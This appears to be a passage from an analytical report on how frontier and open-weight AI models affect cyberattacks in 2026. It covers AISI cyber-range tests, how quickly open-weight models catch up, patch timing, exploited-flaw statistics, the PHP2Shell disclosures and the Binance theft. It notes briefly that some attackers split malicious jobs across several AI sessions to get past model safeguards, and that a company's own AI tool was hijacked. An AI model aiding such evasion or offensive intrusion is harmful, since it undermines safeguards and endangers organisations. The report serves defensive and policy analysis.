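The test conditions matter a great deal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest list.

| Test condition | Effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI had the models' hacking safeguards off | Easier than for an ordinary customer |
| Security software ran, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier than at a company with a security team |
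| A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off | Easier than on a fully configured network |
| The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier than on an up-to-date network |
| A router error let the models reach protected inner services directly | Easier, because they could skip the outer machines |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear, since both defences and likely mistakes were missing |
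| Nobody helped the models | Harder than for an expert using the model as an assistant |

The router error is the most serious of these, because it removed a layer of defence that AISI had meant the models to break through. They still had to defeat the hardened services behind it. The lack of a security team would matter more at a bank, where staff might cut off an intruder after the first alarm. They would have to act quickly, because even the slower of the two models usually finished in under two days, and half of all intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for at least 14. The result shows that a frontier model can get through a carefully built network that nobody is monitoring, and many networks are unmonitored at night and at weekends.

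AISI's published results for Zero Energy don't include an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so a lag of four to six months would put an open-weight model of the same ability between early January and early March 2027. Irregular's results suggest a lag of about eight months for long attacks, which would move the date to May. Until then, attackers who need this level of ability have to get past OpenAI's safeguards or do without it.

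### Why thresholds move

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can build a harder range, and defenders can make real systems harder to attack, so the threshold an open-weight model must reach may be rising.

Suppose that hacking ability can be measured on a single scale. An attacker needs G more points than the best open-weight model has. Open-weight models gain g points a month, and defenders raise the level needed by r points a month. Open-weight models then become good enough after

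G ÷ (g − r) months,

and never do if r is as large as g or larger.

With invented values of 10 for G and 2 for g, the models take five months to reach the level if defenders do nothing, and ten months if defenders raise it by one point every month. A one-time improvement of four points delays them by only two months. Defenders who want to keep a weaker model out permanently have to keep improving as fast as the models do.

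Faster releases give attackers less time to build an exploit. A model that takes ten days to build one from a published fix is no use against people who update within seven. Weekly releases of Firefox and Chrome would have stopped many human attackers, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each Firefox version. To stop attackers who use it, browser makers would have to get fixes to users within hours of publishing them.

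Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Until then, attackers have no published change to study and have to find the flaw themselves. Secrecy may not help for long after the release, even for closed products, since Mythos Preview could already work from Microsoft's compiled fixes. In open-source projects, it also keeps most volunteers from reviewing or testing a fix before it ships.

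Programmers can remove whole groups of flaws by changing the language they write in. In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and one of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from a memory bug. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. The attacker then needs a different kind of flaw, such as a faulty check on who may open a file. But rewriting a large program takes years, and it doesn't protect a company whose administrator's password has leaked.

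Detection raises the reliability an attacker needs. If a company's staff have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps, even a model that never makes a technical mistake will finish only about 19% of the time. AI could help those staff, but Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. If an attacker's model crashes a server, the attacker may simply try another, but a defender whose model disconnects the wrong server may stop a factory.

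Thresholds can also fall. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Installing those patches makes a machine harder to attack, but each patch also gives attackers a new clue, so breaking into unpatched machines takes less ability than it did before the patch was released.

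### Who can keep up

Browsers and cloud services are in the best position. A browser maker can automatically update hundreds of millions of people's browsers, and a cloud provider can repair its own servers without interrupting customers. Both can also pay for frontier models to search continuously for vulnerabilities and hire people to watch for intruders.

A hospital scanner or a factory controller is much harder to change. It may stay in use for decades, and its owner often has to wait for the manufacturer to write a fix and check that it doesn't interfere with treatment or production. Installing the fix then requires taking the machine out of service. Memory-safe code will mostly arrive when the owner buys a new machine. The British government's advisers worry about such targets. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within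 two years and blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

Most small organisations run ordinary computers that they could update, but many have nobody whose job is to do it. Aspen Digital, a US technology policy programme, says models have made flaws easy to find, so the bottleneck is now fixing them. It also points out that the US government's new clearing house for flaw reports, Gold Eagle, has no clear plan for organisations that learn of a flaw but can't afford to fix it.

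Some small organisations can rely on a larger company's defences. A clinic that moves its email from its own server to a large provider gets that provider's patching and monitoring. It still has to manage its own passwords and protect equipment that can't move to the cloud, such as its X-ray machine.

One clinic can therefore have both very hard and very easy targets. GLM-5.3 may be too weak to break into an up-to-date copy of Chrome on the receptionist's computer, yet far stronger than an attacker needs for a VPN gateway with a two-year-old flaw, so the attacker will choose the gateway. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC described attackers combining ready-made attack software with "cheap, capable open models", and said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

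Owners who can't patch can sometimes raise the threshold by exposing less to the internet. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to do this and to patch within hours, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few hospitals could patch every device that quickly, but many could remove a device's login page from the public internet, so that an attacker would first have to break into something else.

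### What a head start is still worth

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter published on the website Lawfare, argued in June 2026 that open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. His main example in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) is a low-skilled hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware. He thinks governments should put less effort into keeping models from attackers and more into securing networks.

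Uren is probably right about ordinary break-ins. By June, open-weight models were good enough to help an attacker into a poorly defended network, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public could no longer prevent that. But Uren also acknowledged that Kimi 2.5, one of those models, was worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, and that open-weight models couldn't yet run fully automated campaigns. Those abilities matter most against hardened targets. GLM-5.3's weights came out two months after the article, which gave browser makers time to remove flaws that no downloadable model was known to exploit. Another head start then began with GPT-6 Astra, at a higher level of capability.

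Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that restricting models makes people less safe. Defenders outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and have more computing power, so they should gain more from a strong model if they can all use it. Saxe wants companies to offer their best hacking-capable models widely, while monitoring users and responding quickly to abuse. Saxe also argues that American developers should publish stronger open-weight models, because relying on Chinese ones is the greater risk.

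Yet defenders need little AI to fix the weaknesses that Saxe most wants fixed, such as administrators' login pages open to the internet, accounts without a second login check, and old software with published flaws. A company can close an exposed login page without Mythos Preview, so restricting the model did little to harm or protect companies with that problem. More access wouldn't necessarily help them either. Like Saxe, Aspen Digital prefers to equip defenders, but it points out that many have no experience of judging what a model finds. It argues that giving them a model without people to check its results "delivers noise without signal".

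Saxe's objection is much stronger for companies with valuable software of their own. A company outside Project Glasswing couldn't search its private code with Mythos Preview. Attackers could download GLM-5.3 as soon as the company could, so it never had a head start in checking that code. Wider access to Mythos Preview would have helped this company, but it would also have given more attackers a chance to get around the safeguards.

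Saxe also argues that skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they want. Even if that's true, a frontier model can let more people do it. A government may not care whether an intrusion costs $168 or several hundred thousand dollars, but most criminals would. Keeping such a model restricted or well guarded is therefore useful even if it doesn't stop intelligence agencies.

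AISI treats the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare. How much of that time they can use depends on how long repairs take. If open-weight models need L days to reach a new level of ability, defenders can usefully search for flaws at that level for

L − time to write the fix − time to install it.

The table allows two weeks for writing the fix, the average for the serious flaws Mythos Preview found. It leaves out the time needed to check and report each flaw.

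| Where the fix has to go | Installation | Search time if L = 120 days | Search time if L = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly releases | 7 days | 99 days | 159 days |
| Organisation at Verizon's median for a complete fix | 43 days | 63 days | 123 days |
| Device that gets fixes after six months | 180 days | none | none |

A browser maker can use most of even a short head start. A typical organisation can benefit from about half to two-thirds of it, provided its suppliers search for the flaws. A fix for the slow device will arrive too late even if somebody finds the flaw on the first day. The device's owner can still use those months to move it behind a firewall, restrict who can connect to it and check that its backups work.

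## What recorded attacks show

By June 2026 open-weight models could help an attacker break into a poorly defended network, and that autumn GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. If attackers are using these abilities, the record of attacks from the second half of 2026 should differ from the earlier record.

### What one would expect

If open-weight models are helping attackers, recorded attacks should show attackers exploiting more flaws, since a model saves them labour, and starting sooner after each flaw becomes public. More of the attackers should have little skill of their own, and investigators should find open-weight models among the files they leave behind. Signs of help with simple break-ins should appear from about June, when GLM-5.2 came out, and signs of help with exploits from September, once attackers had GLM-5.3.

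Most of these changes could happen without open-weight models, though. Closed models help attackers too, and defenders who publish more fixes reveal more flaws for attackers to exploit. If attackers exploit 1% of disclosed flaws and disclosures grow from 50,000 to 75,000 a year, the number exploited grows from 500 to 750 without any attacker becoming more capable. Only traces of the models themselves would link a change to open weights, and those traces are the hardest evidence to get.

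### More flaws in use

The number of exploited flaws has risen. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws up to 27 November and compared them with the same period in 2025.

| Flaws CISA added | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 152 | 172 | +13% |
| August to 27 November | 72 | 152 | +111% |
| Total | 224 | 324 | +45% |

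KBY Technologies is a small IT company, but its monthly figures up to October match those in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*.

The doubling since August is partly due to a quiet autumn in 2025. CISA has been adding flaws about 57% faster since August than it did in the first seven months of 2026. August's 31 additions matched April's. Only September, with 43, and November, with 42 by the 27th, were unusually high, and both came after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The timing fits the argument about open-weight models, but OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and defenders were publishing far more flaws than before.

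The flaws are also newer. Of the 324, 231 have a 2026 catalogue number. Only 42 date from 2023 or earlier, compared with 50 of the 224 a year before. One would expect this if attackers were working from recent fixes.

Ransomware shows no such growth. CISA marked 28 of the 2026 additions as used in ransomware campaigns, compared with 29 of the additions from the same part of 2025. The 2026 figure will probably rise because CISA adds these marks later, as it did on 23 November for a flaw from 2024, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*. CISA has had a year longer to mark the 2025 entries.

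Rapid7's data point to a smaller increase. The company tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). Its total for 2025 was 146, or about 37 a quarter, so the rise is roughly 18% if Rapid7 counted the same way both times. CISA added 100 flaws to its list in that quarter, 63% more than its quarterly average for 2025. CISA also includes older and less severe flaws, which may account for some of the difference.

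CISA's catalogue omits some flaws that attackers use. In November VulnCheck set up decoys in seven countries running OpenEMR, a free program for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. The decoys had newly published flaws. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports 1,053 attacks on eight flaws in under three weeks, from only 12 internet addresses. None of the eight was in CISA's catalogue. The catalogue had gaps in 2025 too, so the comparison between the years holds if CISA misses about the same share of exploited flaws each year. The catalogue also lists each flaw only once, no matter how many victims attackers used it on.

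### How soon attacks begin

Rapid7 found that exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and within a week in 71% of the cases it tracked. Some attackers were faster, reaching VulnCheck's first OpenEMR decoys within a day. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a system programmers use to store and share code, one day after it became public. Attackers had done the same with another GitLab flaw in August.

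A typical organisation installs fixes far too slowly to stop attackers like these, but that was already true in 2025, when attackers often used a flaw by the day it was published. Rapid7's three-day average may also be too short. An average that low suggests it covers only recently disclosed flaws, which would leave out any that attackers first use months from now. The figures show that fast exploitation is common, but they are weak evidence that open-weight models made it faster.

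### Who is attacking, and with what

Evidence about skill comes mostly from single cases. The best is the campaign against 600 firewalls, which ended in February, in which a low-skilled hacker used commercial AI services. Rapid7 reviewed a wider range of threat reports from the third quarter and found that AI played an operational part in 8% of them. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets, while AI helped with tactical decisions and carried out some of the work.

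Christiaan Beek, who heads Rapid7's intelligence team, says AI has driven a real explosion in the discovery of flaws, but that company boards confuse this with exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". The 8% doesn't fully support him, because it includes only reports in which somebody noticed AI. Some of the attackers split a malicious job across several AI sessions to get past safeguards. They were probably using closed models, since someone with a private, modified copy of GLM-5.3 wouldn't need to do this.

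A break-in at a European government agency shows how hard it is to establish what happened in an attack. On 23 October, Unit 42 linked the break-in to newly published flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The intruder had reached stored passwords and login secrets within two hours. The intruder's commands arranged their output under neat labels, which Unit 42 took as a sign that an AI model was reading it. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that Unit 42 withdrew part of this account two days later because it could not confirm that the attacker had got in through those flaws.

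The retraction concerned how the attacker got in, so Unit 42 may still be right that AI was used. But an ordinary script can also print neat labels, and either Claude or GLM-5.3 could produce the same commands. Baines was similarly unsure about OpenEMR, describing the attackers' tools as "purpose-built (or AI-built)". Even if a model's use were confirmed, the attacker might have succeeded without it.

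Exploit code posted online is no better guide. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws. VulnCheck most often rejects a posting because it contains no exploit code.

There is some firmer evidence that attackers use open-weight models. TeamT5 saw Chinese state-linked groups using DeepSeek, and in November the NCSC described attackers using cheap open models. Neither report shows how often attackers use them.

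### What happened in "Black October"

In the third week of October 2026, so many serious software flaws became public that people began calling it "Black October". The most alarming were two in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server.

Two security teams, Calif (working in OpenAI's Patch the Planet project) and Wiz (part of Google Cloud), found the PHP flaws independently. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that they used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models. An audit had already pointed out one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. For that flaw, the models therefore helped mainly by producing the exploit.

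The two teams and the maintainers had planned to publish on 22 October. News of the flaws leaked on the 20th, without details of how they worked, and PHP brought its fix forward by a day. Many servers could not get it. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a count of about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported a PHP version too old to receive fixes, 59% of all those that reported a version. (Nobody had confirmed that every old version had the flaws.)

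Attackers tried to use PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests by the evening of 25 October. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on 26 October.

Few of the attempts worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors up to 28 October and two confirmed successes, both from the same address. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successes on decoy servers, but had set them up in a way that favoured the attacker. In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs warns against treating many attempts, one working exploit and a mass attack as the same thing.

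On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had exploited PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government.

GitLab fixed two flaws of the highest possible severity in one month. The later one could let someone without an account run code on a company's own GitLab server, and it affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). An attacker soon tried to exploit it on the server of Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system. Alpine rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab hadn't removed the flaw, because part of it was in Ruby, a separate component. This suggests that patching figures may overstate how many machines are safe.

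PHP2Shell is mainly evidence about what defenders can find with frontier models, but it also tests the claim that attackers can quickly turn any published fix into an exploit. Silcock suggests assuming that an exploit is in circulation as soon as a project announces a patch. Yet five days after the fix, with security companies running models on the flaws all week, CrowdSec knew of no public exploit that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had one and kept it private. So a skilled team could build a reliable exploit within days, but most of the attackers whose attempts GreyNoise recorded apparently could not.

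### Lambert's test

A few weeks earlier, in early October, Lambert had argued that warnings about open-weight models amounted to a falsifiable prediction that current models would cripple computer infrastructure and do harm on an unprecedented scale. Little had visibly changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3's weights came out, so he concluded that the prediction was on course to fail.

On 30 October, after Black October, Lambert revisited what people had said in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would have unknown flaws in almost all software. Lambert thought the first two statements were exaggerated and Mowshowitz's was more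 reasonable.

Critics had replied that people working on frontier AI never forecast a "true disaster". Lambert answered that what matters is how the public and the US government understood the warnings. That is a fair complaint about how the warnings came across, but a test of whether a prediction failed has to use what somebody actually predicted. Wiblin's words come close to the claim Lambert was testing, but Anthropic's "could be severe" gives no date or amount of harm, so a quiet October can't refute it.

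GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect guide to what a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have done. By the time attackers had GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for more than four months, and Firefox alone had fixed hundreds. Those flaws would still have been open to criminals who had Mythos Preview in April. Lambert could reply that much other software remained unfixed, since maintainers were slow to patch what Mythos Preview found, and that attackers had still done little with GLM-5.3. Both arguments are reasonable, and recorded attacks can't show which is right because the leak never happened.

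A month was also too short for some kinds of harm to be discovered. Ransomware attackers announce themselves, but half of Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for four months or more. If a spy agency had broken in with GLM-5.3 on 1 September, its victim would typically find out around 1 January.

Lambert largely stood by his view, but he now distinguished the much harder work technology companies were having to do from public infrastructure going down, which was not happening. He wrote that the trouble had so far affected those who run large digital services, though that could change. He also gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

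Government warnings are just as hard to check for accuracy. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. The rise in CISA's catalogue since August is consistent with that warning, but "dramatically" could describe increases of very different sizes.

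If CISA keeps adding flaws to its catalog of exploited flaws at the pace of January to July 2026, it will add about 147 in the first half of 2027. At the pace since August, it will add about 231. A total near 147 would suggest that the autumn increase was a temporary surge of disclosures, and a total above 300 would mean that exploitation was still accelerating.

### The Binance theft

While Lambert was writing, news came of a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

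The hijacked tool belonged to Binance, so the case differs from the disaster that Lambert said hadn't happened, despite the initial resemblance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the use of Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems, but is little evidence of what attackers can do with a model of their own.

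Segal may be underestimating the attackers' use of AI, since a model could have helped with the fake interviews or the planning without leaving a trace. But a state-backed group that can spend months on one target needs a cheap model less than almost any other attacker does. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have long suffered large thefts, so thefts from them are a poor measure of new harm.

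The theft also shows why money lost is a bad way to test these predictions. At Verizon's median ransom, $6.3 billion equals about 45,000 payments, so a single theft of that size would hide any rise or fall in ordinary extortion.

### Why there hasn't been more damage

Recorded attacks from late 2026 show attackers using many more flaws than a year earlier. But the record shows no matching rise in ransomware, and no large attack that investigators have traced to an open-weight model. Several explanations are possible, and different observations would support each.

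| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models aren't good enough yet | They fail in tests that start outside an ordinary company network with its usual defences running |
| Attackers adopt new tools slowly | Attacks with GLM-5.3 keep growing in 2027 even where nobody has switched to a better model |
| Old methods still pay | Attackers use AI-built exploits mainly on organisations that have closed the old routes |
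| Other steps hold attackers back | Break-ins rise much faster than ransoms and thefts |
| Defenders used the head start well | Exploited flaws rise less in software that defenders searched with Mythos Preview than in similar software |
| The use is hidden | Investigators often find open-weight models when they get hold of attackers' servers |

GLM-5.3 has already attacked Firefox successfully in tests, so a lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. But it could explain why nobody has seen open-weight models carry out large numbers of intrusions by themselves. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the entire job, but not to do extra work before then unless they have to. If so, adoption is slow partly because of what the models still can't do. An attacker who would first have to build an expensive setup around GLM-5.3 may decide to wait.

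Sanabria had also seen no increase in the use of zero-days by September, which fits the idea that old flaws are still enough. The newer flaws in CISA's catalogue don't necessarily contradict this, because the catalogue records only when CISA adds a flaw. If attackers keep using a flaw that CISA listed in 2022, that use doesn't appear in the 2026 count.

The ransomware figures are the best evidence that even if finding a way in has become easier, other steps, such as getting paid, hold attackers back. CISA's additions to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities doubled in the autumn, but the number marked as used in ransomware stayed flat over the year. Rapid7 counted 55 ransomware incidents at government bodies in the ten most affected countries in the third quarter, up from 48 in the second.

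It is harder to show that defenders' work explains the calm. KBY Technologies lists entries separately for five of Project Glasswing's launch partners: Microsoft, Cisco, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux kernel. Exploited flaws in their products rose 39%, from 66 to 92, compared with 47% for everyone else. Cisco accounts for most of the increase, going from 7 to 22, while the total for the other four rose only 19%. The head start might explain that smaller rise, but five vendors are too few to tell.

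Hidden use would explain why investigators so rarely name an open-weight model. Saxe expected attackers to use such models to look for zero-days "in the shadows". A private model hides the attacker's requests, but ransomware victims still notice that their files are locked, so secrecy can explain the lack of traces much better than the flat ransomware count. In espionage, the attacker hides the intrusion as well, so much could be happening undetected.

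The most useful evidence would come from servers that attackers leave open by mistake, like those that exposed the firewall campaign and the DeepSeek operation. This sample would overrepresent careless attackers, but it wouldn't depend on what an AI company can see. If investigators examined 30 such servers from 2027 and found open-weight models on 15, hidden use would be a serious explanation. If they found them on only one or two, it would look much more likely that most attackers hadn't yet started using the models they could download.
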